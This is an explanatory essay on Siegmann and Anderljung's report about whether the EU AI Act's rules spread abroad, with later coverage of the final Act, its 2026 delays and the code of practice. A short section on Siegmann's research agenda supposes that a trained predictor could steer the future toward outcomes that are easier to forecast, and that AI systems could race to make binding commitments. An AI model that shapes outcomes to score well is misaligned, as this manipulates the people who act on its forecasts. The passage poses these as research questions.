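# Charlotte Siegmann on the Brussels Effect and the EU AI Act's global reach

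## Charlotte Siegmann's work and the question behind the report

Charlotte Siegmann is an economist who has written about the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) and about what economics can contribute to AI safety. In August 2022 she and Markus Anderljung, a policy researcher, published *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a report of about ninety pages on the European Union's planned AI law, the AI Act. The law would apply only to AI systems in the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung asked whether it would also change AI products and AI laws elsewhere, and tentatively concluded that parts of it would.

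The "Brussels Effect" is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU. The name comes from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who used it as the title of a 2012 article and a 2020 book. The effect can be de facto, when companies follow EU rules outside the EU although no local law requires it, or de jure, when other governments adopt laws influenced by EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 privacy law, had both effects. Companies changed their products in several countries outside the EU, and other governments, including California's, passed similar laws.

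Siegmann and Anderljung used the term "Brussels Effect" more broadly than some writers do. They counted any spread of EU rules, whether through markets or diplomacy, and treated it as a matter of degree. That makes it fairly easy for their conclusion to be true, since a few companies applying a few of the requirements abroad would already count as a partial effect.

They expected the de facto effect mainly from large US technology companies selling what the Act calls high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that manages workers. They also thought the de jure effect was likely, particularly in countries that trade heavily with the EU. Its most important form might be other governments adopting the EU's account of what a responsible developer has to do, they thought. They did not expect US or Chinese rules to spread as far.

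When the report came out, Siegmann was a predoctoral fellow in economics at the University of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Fellows spend a year or two assisting senior researchers at the institute and in Oxford's economics department, usually with an academic career in mind. Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI, an Oxford research organisation that hosts *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* on its website. The two contributed equally and put their names in random order, so the report has no lead author. *The Brussels Effect and AI*, Siegmann and Anderljung's summary dated 1 June 2023, still lists her as a predoctoral fellow. Two months later, she gave her affiliation as the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on the title page of her research agenda, *Economics and AI Risk* (2023).

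### What the draft Act required

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Siegmann and Anderljung assessed this draft and mostly left aside the amendments that the European Parliament and the Council, where the member governments sit, were working on. The draft sorted AI systems into four levels by how likely they were to harm particular people, and it did not count small harms to a great many people.

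| Risk level | What it covered | Duty | Maximum fine (the higher of the two) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful manipulation through subliminal techniques or a group's vulnerabilities; social scoring by public authorities; live biometric identification by police in public places, with some exceptions | Ban | €30 million or 6% of global turnover |
| High | AI in certain products, such as medical devices; AI in listed uses, such as hiring | Meet set requirements and pass a conformity assessment | €20 million or 4% (for the data requirements, €30 million or 6%) |
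| Limited | Chatbots, emotion recognition, realistic AI-generated images, audio and video | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | €20 million or 4% |
| Minimal | Everything else | None, though providers could follow voluntary codes | None |

Most of the draft's weight lay on the high-risk level, which covered an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. A system could land there in two ways. It could be a product, or a safety component of one, that fell under any of twelve EU product safety laws and already needed a check by an outside body. Medical devices, toys and machinery are the main examples. (Cars and aircraft come under other safety laws, and the draft put no new duties on their makers.)

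The system could also qualify if its use was on a list with eight headings: biometric identification, critical infrastructure such as water and electricity, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration, and the courts. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the employment heading probably covered nearly every gig-economy company, from Uber to Deliveroo, as well as the growing business of software for hiring and staff scheduling. The Commission could later add uses that fitted one of the eight headings and posed similar risks.

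The provider of a high-risk system would have to identify its risks, reduce them through design, tell users about any that remained, and keep monitoring the system after sale. It would also have to write technical documentation and keep records. The people overseeing the system would have to be able to understand its limits and stop it. The system would have to be accurate, robust against errors and secure against attack, including attacks that corrupt the data it learns from. Before the provider could sell the system in the EU, it would have to pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets these requirements. The provider would then add the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. Each member state would name an authority to enforce the rules.

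The draft did not settle questions such as how accurate an AI system must be. Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, debated the law with Anderljung at a Berlin think tank in autumn 2022. In Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Transcript for the Policy Debate "The Brussels effect"*, he expects the exact standards to come mostly from European standards bodies such as CENELEC. If he is right, engineers on technical committees, as well as legislators, would have a considerable part in shaping whatever spread abroad.

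The draft's requirement that training and testing data be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete" drew particular complaints. No real dataset meets that standard. Microsoft, Google, Facebook and DeepMind told the Commission that meeting it was unnecessary in some cases and impossible in others. The draft's preamble used softer wording, and in early 2022 the French presidency of the Council proposed that data need be free of errors only "to the best extent possible".

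In its impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements and proving compliance would cost 6 to 10 percent of the investment in developing a high-risk system. It called this a theoretical maximum because it had assumed that companies did not already meet any of the requirements. A study the Commission had ordered put the cost at up to 17 percent of development costs. Siegmann and Anderljung gave both numbers and called regulatory costs exceedingly difficult to predict, which seems right because nobody had yet written the standards that companies would have to meet.

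General-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks, such as large language models, were not on the high-risk list. Policymakers in Brussels were still debating in 2022 whether to include them, and the final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, set separate obligations for them.

### Why the authors asked

In 2019 incoming Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and German chancellor Angela Merkel each called for a GDPR for AI. EU policymakers later promised that passing the first comprehensive AI law would give Europe influence over AI worldwide. Anderljung told the Stiftung Neue Verantwortung audience that he and Siegmann had looked for a sustained study of that claim and found none.

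They had a practical reason as well. Both wanted to know how much it was worth, for someone worried about the risks of advanced AI, to work on policy in the EU. The case for doing so went roughly as follows:

1. EU rules will affect how advanced AI turns out, at least where they apply.
2. People who try can make those rules better.
3. The rules will spread around the world.
4. If all of that holds, people who want to shape AI's effect on the world should try to improve the EU's rules.

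The authors found the first two steps likely. They were unsure about the third, so they wrote a report on it. They admitted that the fourth is tricky too, because the same effort might do more good elsewhere, especially if outsiders can improve EU law only slightly. Finding that the law spreads partially raises the value of EU policy work for a reader who had assumed it would stop at the border, and lowers it for one who had assumed the whole world would comply.

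The report mostly deals with whether EU rules will spread, rather than whether they should. Alongside it, the two authors said they were perhaps 75 percent confident that a stronger Brussels Effect would be desirable. They were more confident that improving the quality of the rules was a good idea, and expected that work to be more valuable.

Their main argument in favour is that the de facto effect counteracts the competition people often fear, in which companies seek out the weakest rules and governments weaken their own to keep them. It does so because it can make following the stricter rule the profitable choice even where the law does not require it. Other governments can also regulate with little damage to their own AI industries by copying a rule their companies already follow. And if laboratories in different countries work under similar rules, they may come to understand the risks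 in similar ways.

The spread of EU rules could also do harm. If the rules are mediocre, they might crowd out better ones. Similar rules everywhere are harder to correct once they prove inadequate, and they leave governments fewer experiments to learn from. The rules might also reach US companies but not Chinese ones. Regulation may slow AI development, though greater legal certainty could speed it up. Regulation will also steer developers towards systems that can comply cheaply, which helps only if the requirements are well designed.

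The authors did not offer a method for adding these up, so the 75 percent is a judgement. Their ranking of the two goals is easier to defend, because better rules help people in the EU even if other countries ignore them, while spreading the rules is worthwhile only if they are good.

The two goals can conflict when rules are drafted. In the debate, Anderljung gave the example of a requirement to train models on local data. A company that had to retrain its whole model on EU data before selling it in the EU would end up with a separate European model and have little reason to offer it elsewhere. Engler saw a different conflict. It seemed to him that EU policymakers sometimes used the prospect of setting a global standard as a reason to hurry, and he preferred that they take the time to get the protections right.

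### Economics and AI risk

Siegmann's agenda of August 2023 covers much more than one European law. She marked it as preliminary, version 0.1, and it is largely a list of problems economists might work on. The first half is about governance, and the second is about what she calls controllability, which means getting general-purpose AI systems to reliably do what people want.

In the governance half, she describes AI as a dual-use good: like nuclear or biological technology, it can raise well-being or do great damage, depending on who has it. Governments have often kept such goods away from bad actors, but Siegmann expects this to be much harder with AI because far more organisations build it, most of them for profit. A thief can also copy a model without the owner noticing, which is hardly possible with an enrichment plant. The danger could come from almost any side, including terrorists,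 careless scientists, foreign governments and one's own government with better surveillance tools. She mentions the 2022 US export controls on some Nvidia chips, which the company soon found ways around.

Siegmann leaves open whether any of this amounts to a market failure, meaning a market that produces bad results if left alone. She points out that humans are also dual-use, and that this does not by itself mean the labour market has a problem.

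On development, she asks when a society should ban some kinds of AI, at least temporarily, and when developers should release their models openly, which makes misuse easier but might also reduce inequality. She also asks what sort of organisation should build the most powerful systems. In 2023 a nonprofit board had final authority over OpenAI, Anthropic was a public-benefit corporation, and Google DeepMind belonged to a listed company. She cites her own blog post on a "truly public multinational firm" as one alternative. On deployment, she asks what a company should do if it finds that its new system far exceeds human experts at strategy, coding and manipulative persuasion. It could release the system, hand it to a state, or give it to the United Nations.

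Siegmann hopes that forecasts of AI's capabilities and risks could sharpen the debate over AI policy, as estimates of the social cost of carbon (the monetary damage from one more tonne of emissions) have done for climate policy. She sees limits to the comparison, because AI may develop faster and is harder to quantify, and she expects scientists to keep disagreeing about it much more than they do about the climate.

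The controllability half is more technical, and Siegmann is more cautious there about what economics can offer. The obvious parallel is the principal-agent problem, in which an employer cannot watch an employee all the time or write a contract that covers every case. A developer likewise cannot specify a goal that holds up in every situation. Siegmann thinks the analogy shows why the problem is hard, but she has not found it much help in solving it. One difference is that a developer can train an AI system to have other preferences.

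She sees more promise in narrower questions, and one of them concerns AI systems that make predictions. Economists reward forecasters with proper scoring rules, formulas under which an honest probability earns the best expected score. The quadratic rule is a standard example. A forecaster who gives an event the probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² if it happens and *p*² if it does not. If the true probability is *q*, the expected loss comes to

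(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*).

If the forecast is honest, *p* = *q* and the first term is zero. The second term measures how unpredictable the event is, and the forecaster normally cannot change it. But if people act on the forecast, the forecast can change *q*, and the second term shrinks as *q* approaches 0 or 1. An honest forecaster loses 0.25 on average at *q* = 0.5 and less than 0.05 at *q* = 0.95. Training a powerful system to minimise this loss may therefore favour forecasts that make the future easier to predict, whether or not anyone wants that future. Siegmann asks how to reward a superhuman predictor reliably when its predictions change what people do or which questions they ask it next.

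Another of her questions comes from game theory. AI systems might be able to bind themselves to future actions more firmly than people can, for instance by changing their own source code, and might be able to prove to others that they had done so. This could help them cooperate in situations like the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by betraying the other even though both would be better off if both cooperated. But the agent that commits first may get the better deal, so each has an incentive to commit early, under time pressure and perhaps on mistaken beliefs, and their commitments may be incompatible. She calls this the commitment race problem, and asks what norms would keep AI systems out of such races and which commitments developers should program into them from the start.

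## Why companies might apply EU AI rules outside the EU

When the EU tightens its rules, a company that sells both there and elsewhere must decide whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it must offer a compliant product there and decide what to sell in other countries. Siegmann and Anderljung call selling the same product everywhere "non-differentiation" and keeping a separate version for other countries "differentiation". A de facto Brussels Effect requires the company to stay and choose non-differentiation. In practice, the company makes both decisions together, because staying in the EU may be worthwhile under one plan but not the other.

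### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford named five conditions under which EU rules spread through markets. The EU's market has to be large, its regulators have to be capable, and its rules have to be stricter than those of other countries. Demand and supply have to be inelastic, meaning that buyers and sellers do not react much to the rules, for instance by taking their business elsewhere. Production has to be indivisible, so that making one version for the EU and another for everyone else is impractical or too expensive.

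Siegmann and Anderljung kept the condition about strictness and reworked the other four. They widened market size to "market properties", because even a large market's rules won't spread if only local firms serve it. EU law changed products in many countries in the chemicals industry, which is global, but EU rules had no such effect in the metal industry, which is mostly regional. Rules are also more likely to spread when a few big firms dominate. These firms earn enough in the EU to cover the fixed costs of complying, and they can more easily settle on the same strategy, so that none of them undercuts the rest. Google and Facebook, for example, applied the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech worldwide.

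Siegmann and Anderljung split regulatory capacity into expertise, coherence among the member states, the power to punish, and the advantage of moving first. They were least sure about the power to punish, which matters because companies that can ignore a rule inside the EU have little reason to follow it elsewhere. The draft Act allowed large fines, but the Commission expected each member state to need only 1 to 25 extra staff, and the providers of most systems on the high-risk list could assess their own compliance. GDPR enforcement in Ireland, whose privacy regulator oversees several of the largest technology companies, also gave cause for concern. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties reported in 2021 that 98 percent of the major GDPR cases referred to Ireland remained unresolved.

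"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" also divides inelasticity into four questions: whether buyers prefer compliant products, whether they can move their purchases out of the EU, what substitutes they have, and how suppliers respond. It replaces indivisibility with a comparison between the cost of making a separate version for the EU and the cost of applying EU rules everywhere. This last change matters most for AI, because companies can almost always make a second version of their software.

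### Staying or leaving

Nobody had a rigorous figure for the size of the EU's AI market in 2022, so the authors compared three rough ones. Europe accounted for about $17 billion of the $85 billion that the world spent on AI in 2021, or 20 percent, though this included countries outside the EU such as Norway and Switzerland. The Commission assumed that the EU's share of AI matched its share of software and arrived at 22 percent. The EU's share of world GDP was 15 percent. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that its share of the AI market was probably at least 15 percent. (Their closing summary of the de facto effect gives 5 to 20 percent instead, but none of the three estimates supports a figure as low as 5.)

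High-risk systems make up 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market, so the main requirements might apply directly to only 1 to 3 percent of the world market. But a company's decision depends on the EU's share of sales of its particular product, and the EU can have a much larger share of those sales than of the AI market as a whole. For example, the EU is one of the biggest buyers of medical devices.

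Whether the extra development costs would drive companies out of the EU market depends partly on their profit margins. The Commission put these costs at 6 to 10 percent, and the study it had ordered put them at up to 17 percent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite venicture capitalists who put the average AI company's profit margin at 50 to 60 percent, and they suggest that a 10 percent rise in costs could reduce it to between 40 and 50 percent. That estimate is too pessimistic, because a company with revenue of 100 and costs of 50 would then have costs of 55 and a margin of 45 percent, while one that started with a 60 percent margin would still have 56 percent. However, many AI companies make losses, and the average margin is a poor guide to how they would respond.

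Customers cannot easily escape the rules either. The draft covered imports, and people won't leave the EU for cheaper AI, just as they don't leave for cheaper restaurant meals. Business customers can move more easily, since a manufacturer could build its next factory elsewhere to avoid the rules on AI in machinery. The authors expected the damage to come slowly, as smaller companies, which find fixed costs hardest to bear, launched their products in other markets first. The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* similarly concludes that large American firms will probably stay and some smaller ones may leave.

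### One version or two

A company that stays has to pay the fixed cost of meeting EU rules whatever it sells elsewhere, so this cost drops out of the second decision. Selling the EU version abroad is at least as profitable as selling a separate one if

R_c − V_c ≥ R_n − V_n − F_n − D.

The letter c marks the EU-compliant version and n the non-EU version. R is revenue outside the EU, and V is the part of the compliance cost there that grows with sales. F_n is the fixed cost of meeting other countries' rules with the non-EU version. D is the extra cost of developing and maintaining two products.

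An invented company would get 100 in revenue abroad from a separate version of its product, but only 95 from the EU version, which customers there like slightly less. Its variable compliance costs abroad are 3 for the EU version and 1 for the separate version, which also has a fixed cost of 1. The EU version therefore earns 92 after costs. If duplication costs 1, the separate version earns 97, and the company keeps two versions. If duplication costs 12, the separate version earns only 86, and the company sells the EU version everywhere. The two options earn the same when duplication costs 6.

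Other changes can also affect whether one version or two is more profitable. Suppose customers abroad see EU compliance as a mark of quality, so that R_c rises to 101. One version is then more profitable even if duplication costs only 1 (98 against 97). Or suppose D is still 12, but the market outside the EU is twice as large. Revenues and variable costs double while the fixed costs stay the same, and the company goes back to two versions (185 against 184). This is why the EU's share of the market matters as well as its absolute size.

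The variable cost V_c is easy to underestimate because software is cheap to copy, but some compliance costs grow with the number of users. A 2021 report estimated that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, and a company needs more moderators as it gains users. The cost of human oversight for high-risk systems could grow in the same way.

The formula makes the simplifying assumption that a product that meets EU rules also meets every other country's. If another country passes a conflicting rule, the company needs two versions anyway. A company may also have separate versions already, as is common in finance and among Western firms selling in China, in which case it would save little by merging them.

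### Early forking

The cost of making separate versions for the EU and other markets depends mainly on how early in development they diverge. A developer designs a system, gathers data, trains a model on it, often fine-tunes the model by training it further for a particular task, tests it and adds an interface. If EU rules affect the data or the training, making two versions requires training two models. The company then pays twice for computing power and engineers, and it may lose some of the benefit of improving a single product with data from all its users. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking. They cite an estimate that training GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cost $4.6 million, and note that the computing power used for leading models was doubling about every six months.

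Making separate versions of a product costs much less when they diverge late in development. When Europe revised its driver-assistance rules in 2018, Tesla complied by removing some Autopilot functions there through a software update and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Cars are a standard example of a product that manufacturers prefer to build in one version, and Anderljung uses California's emission limits to explain the de facto effect. But manufacturers can vary a car's software between markets far more easily than they can vary its assembly line.

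### What companies did under the GDPR

In 2022, the best evidence on company behaviour came from privacy law. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 Princeton thesis by Jeremy Colvin, who found that 58 percent of popular websites offered US users the right both to have their data erased and to take it to another service. Microsoft required all its suppliers to comply with the GDPR, which put pressure even on Australian software firms with no EU customers. WhatsApp, however, applied some of the most criticised parts of its compulsory January 2021 privacy update only to users outside Europe.

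Although 58 percent is a substantial share, many sites did not offer both rights, and some that did may have been preparing for the privacy law California passed in 2018. The GDPR also had two advantages that the draft AI Act mostly lacked. It governs how companies collect and manage data, which comes at the start of development, so a company that wanted two versions of a product would have to develop them separately from early on. It also applies to organisations worldwide that offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The authors therefore doubted how much of the GDPR's success would carry over to AI.

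### Which uses and which requirements

Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions for particular uses of AI are more cautious than their remarks on the industry in general, because much of the high-risk list concerned governments and regional businesses.

| Use of AI | De facto effect? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, toys, machinery and other products under EU safety law | Likely | Whether the Act adds new requirements |
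| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Whether the Act covers them, how large the high-risk market becomes, and whether compliance affects training |
| Hiring and worker management | Plausible, but uncertain | Whether buyers think compliance improves the product, and how regional the market is |
| Biometric identification, legal software | Perhaps | Whether the EU's requirements become the gold standard |
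| Credit scoring, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement | Unlikely | Could change if global vendors supply these systems |
| Chatbots and realistic AI-generated content | Likely for some, but probably weak | Whether customers value disclosure |
| Banned uses | Mostly unlikely | Perhaps for manipulation, if the ban reaches social media recommendations |

Medical devices are the clearest case. Manufacturers usually design one product to satisfy both EU and US regulators, which opens most other markets. Much of the development cost goes on studies of safety and effectiveness, which a company might have to repeat for a second version. The case is much weaker for credit scoring, because national firms do most of it under national rules.

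For general-purpose models, the authors saw several reasons a developer might comply. The law might require it, or the developer might want the reputational benefit or plan to sell high-risk systems itself. A business customer could also demand compliance by contract, for instance to use a language model to summarise job applicants' answers. But a developer could instead stay out of the high-risk market. OpenAI's rules for GPT-3 already prohibited applications that helped decide who was eligible for credit, jobs or housing.

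Companies are also more likely to apply some requirements outside the EU than others. Once a company has written documentation for the EU, it loses little by giving it to customers elsewhere. Work on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity often improves the underlying model, which the company can use everywhere. Risk management may spread because much of its cost is fixed. The Commission's study estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. Risk management could also have an indirect effect, because if monitoring in Europe reveals a fault, a US court might expect the company to have known that its American product had the same one. Siegmann and Anderljung also speculate that this could instead lead some companies to separate their products, so that a fault found in Europe would not implicate the others.

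Data requirements could either encourage or discourage selling a single version worldwide. Collecting more representative data means changing a system at an early stage, which makes a second version expensive and so favours selling one. But the draft also told providers to take into account the "specific geographical" setting in which a system was meant to be used. Under a strict reading, this is the local-data rule that Anderljung warned about, and R_c would fall if the European model performed worse elsewhere. If other countries made the same demand for their own data, a single version would become impossible. A milder reading, under which a company could fine-tune a global model on EU data, would weaken the de facto effect much less.

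### Engler's case for a limited effect

In June 2022, two months before Siegmann and Anderljung published, Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Brussels Effect would be limited. Much of his reasoning is the same as theirs. He expected manufacturers of regulated products to follow the Act abroad, because making two versions requires two conveyor belts and two sets of tests. He expected little Brussels Effect from government uses, and thought the bans would mostly stay within the EU. When they debated at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung that November, Anderljung wondered whether they agreed on everything except how to summarise their conclusions.

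Engler differs from Siegmann and Anderljung partly because he defines the Brussels Effect more narrowly. For him, it means that the EU sets a worldwide standard by itself because companies want to sell to its 450 million consumers. He doubted that the EU alone would set the rules for AI in products. European standards bodies have worked closely with international ones for decades, which gives foreign companies and governments a way to influence the details. The US makes more medical technology than any other country and exports more of it to the EU than to any other market, so its manufacturers have a strong reason to take part. A US company might then help to write an EU rule and apply it worldwide. Siegmann and Anderljung would count this as a Brussels Effect and Engler would count it only in part, but all three expect the same devices to change.

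Their disagreement about hiring software is more substantial. Engler pointed out that developers often build a separate model for each job posting, suited to the local language, data and employment law. These developers already pay most of the cost of duplication, so a separate EU version adds little expense. He thought they might keep the same records everywhere for convenience, but would not pay for risk management and human oversight where nobody required them. This partly contradicts the idea that risk management is a fixed cost. That may be true for a company that sells a single system, but a company with hundreds of models could have to repeat much of the work for each. Engler's objection seems strongest for human oversight, which takes people's time wherever the system runs.

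Engler thought it would be hard to separate out a European model for a platform like LinkedIn, whose recommendations draw on a worldwide network of users, so changes made for the EU would affect the whole site. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed. In the debate, Anderljung said that Uber might or might not extend its EU changes to other markets, depending on whether it used one algorithm for many markets or a different one in each, and Engler took the same view. Software that multinational companies use to manage their staff is an intermediate case. The vendor might comply everywhere so that its clients could use the product in Europe, or it might charge more for European use.

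Engler argued more broadly that code is much more flexible than a conveyor belt. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* makes a similar distinction between physical and digital goods. Britain created its own safety mark after leaving the EU but had to keep accepting the EU's CE mark for most products, largely because many firms did not want a separate assessment for a relatively small market. Digital companies can more easily offer different versions of their products in different markets, and some later made versions only for Europe, according to The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*.

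The two debaters disagreed about how the law should treat general-purpose models. Anderljung thought the Council's plan to regulate them was moving in the right direction. Engler called it "deeply confused" and wanted most of the responsibility to fall on the company that used a model for a high-risk purpose. His approach would probably weaken the de facto effect, because the original developer would have less reason to change how it trained the model unless its customers insisted.

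Engler expected the chatbot rule to spread further than Siegmann and Anderljung did. Telling visitors that they are talking to an AI system is a trivial change, so he thought most websites would do it worldwide, although apps designed for particular countries might not. Siegmann and Anderljung agreed that the change was trivial, but noted that showing the notice only to Europeans would be trivial too. With V_c and D both close to zero, the decision depends on whether customers abroad prefer a chatbot that identifies itself. A 2018 California law that required some large websites to disclose their bots could have offered a test, but Siegmann and Anderljung found no study of whether the practice had spread to other states.

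## How the predictions about companies compare with the final Act

The final Act, in force since 1 August 2024, kept the draft's four risk levels and most of its requirements for high-risk systems. Its biggest addition is a separate set of duties for general-purpose AI models, which Siegmann and Anderljung had considered only as a possible amendment. By their reasoning, this addition makes a de facto effect more likely. Some of the smaller changes make it less likely.

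### From the draft to the final Act

Providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), about 32 times the roughly 3.1 × 10²³ used to train GPT-3. At the growth rate Siegmann and Anderljung cited, a doubling every six months, the computation used to train leading models would increase 32-fold in two and a half years.

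Most of these duties concern the model itself and, like documentation for high-risk systems, cost little extra to apply outside the EU. Copyright is a case of early forking, because leaving out works whose owners have objected changes the training data. Safeguards added after training are different, because a company could switch off a filter for non-EU users at little cost. The Center for AI Policy thought only the required evaluations might lead companies to make separate versions, because they could delay European launches, and it called even that incentive tenuous.

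The demand for error-free data became more realistic. High-risk systems now need data that is sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete for its purpose, much as the French presidency had proposed. A rule that companies can follow gives them less reason to leave the EU or ignore the law, which probably helps the de facto effect. It also gives them less reason to rebuild their datasets, which reduces the cost of keeping two versions. The final Act still tells providers to consider the geographical setting where a system will operate, so Anderljung's worry about local data remains.

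The maximum fine for breaking a ban rose from 6 to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, or €35 million if that is higher. For most other breaches, it fell from 4 to 3 percent, or €15 million if that is higher, and for breaches of the data requirements it fell from 6 percent to the same level. Maximum fines therefore rose for the bans, which Siegmann and Anderljung mostly expected to stay within the EU, and fell for the high-risk requirements, which they expected to spread. The Brussels Times calls the Act's penalties far more punitive than those of most other EU technology laws, but the 3 percent maximum is lower than the GDPR's 4 percent. I doubt one percentage point changes many decisions, though the lower maximum slightly weakens the case for a de facto effect.

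Under the draft Act, people could write to the authorities, but the authorities did not have to investigate, and Siegmann and Anderljung feared that this would weaken enforcement. The final Act gives anyone who suspects a breach the right to complain, and authorities must take complaints into account. This right is still weaker than the GDPR's, but it raises the chance that someone will catch a company breaking the rules, which makes a de facto effect slightly more likely.

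The law's territorial reach changed less. The draft already covered foreign providers selling in the EU and foreign companies whose systems produced output for use there. The final Act keeps both rules and adds providers of general-purpose models, wherever they are based (scope article, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) counts this reach as a burden on US companies, the leading suppliers of models and systems to the EU.

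When an American company follows the Act for its European customers, it is obeying a law that applies to it, which is not a Brussels Effect. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, separates this direct legal duty from three other pressures: contracts with customers, the need to show evidence of good governance to win European business, and scrutiny from supervisors or the public. A Kenyan supplier might change its product for any of these reasons. The Act's coverage of foreign companies still makes a de facto Brussels Effect more likely, because more of them have to pay for an EU version.

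In September 2022, a month after Siegmann and Anderljung published their report, the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped people sue over harm from AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused the harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The EU did update its general product liability law, which now explicitly covers software and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that more than a dozen countries had copied the 1985 version, although it produced little litigation even in Europe. Without the AI directive, companies face less legal risk in Europe and so have less reason to change their products anywhere.

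### Which duties apply in December 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act before most of the high-risk duties had begun to apply. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for classifying high-risk systems, the requirements for those systems and the obligations of the companies that provide and use them. For the listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, the date moved by sixteen months to 2 December 2027. For AI in products covered by EU safety law, it moved by a year to 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reasons were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities.

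| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots and AI-generated content; Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
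| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Duties for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Siegmann and Anderljung's central prediction was that companies would apply the high-risk requirements outside the EU. Nobody can fully test this prediction yet, because no company has to meet those requirements inside the EU yet. Some companies may have prepared early, but they would have done so without final standards and despite having good reason to wait.

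A high-risk system already on the EU market before its compliance deadline is exempt from the new duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is meant for public authorities. A manufacturer that has sold one unit by then can keep selling that model. A company could therefore keep selling an old version in Europe and a newer one elsewhere, which would be the opposite of a Brussels Effect. This seems more plausible for machines than for software that changes every few weeks.

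Several of the amendments matter for the de facto effect, although Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers them more cosmetic than real and thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the effect likely for machinery, among other products, but the Act's high-risk requirements will no longer apply to machinery directly. The Commission must instead write similar requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. A narrower definition of "safety component" also leaves out AI that only assists users or improves performance. For medical devices, toys and some other products, the Commission can limit the Act's requirements where existing law already gives equal protection. Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction for products was conditional on the Act adding something new.

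Funcas' *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) argues that announcing a far-reaching law and then delaying it damages the EU's credibility and gives other countries time to choose a different approach. This fits Siegmann and Anderljung's view that moving first is an advantage. But a delay weakens the de facto effect mainly if companies come to expect further delays or if other countries adopt conflicting rules in the meantime, because it does not change the cost of making a second version of a product.

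Enforcement has become stronger in one respect. Siegmann and Anderljung worried about small national authorities, but the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. The amendments also strengthened its powers over many systems that developers build on their own models. The office can inspect companies and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, reports that in September 2026 national and EU officials discussed enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents.

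### The code of practice

The predictions can be tested earlier on general-purpose models, because the duties for new ones have applied since August 2025. In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that independent experts had drafted to help providers comply. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, though the last applies only to models with systemic risk. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a framework for managing severe risks, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons or people losing control of a model. It also sends the AI Office a report on each model before release.

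Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the code, as did the European developers Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories. Companies that refuse the code, such as Meta, must still comply with the law and show in some other way that they do.

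The largest American developers therefore stayed in the EU market and mostly accepted its preferred way of complying. It is harder to establish whether they apply the code worldwide. The results of testing a model for help with biological weapons are relevant everywhere, because people use the same model on every continent. Anyone can also read a published summary of training data. But the full safety reports go to the AI Office, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company keeps every safeguard in place for users outside the EU.

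The Act's contribution is also uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024, all before the code existed. That same month, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Meta, one of the sixteen, published its framework in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the code. Large developers would evidently have written similar frameworks without the EU. California has also required them by law since January 2026, which makes later changes even harder to attribute to the EU. The EU's influence is probably clearest in the details, such as which risks a company must assess and what it has to tell a regulator.

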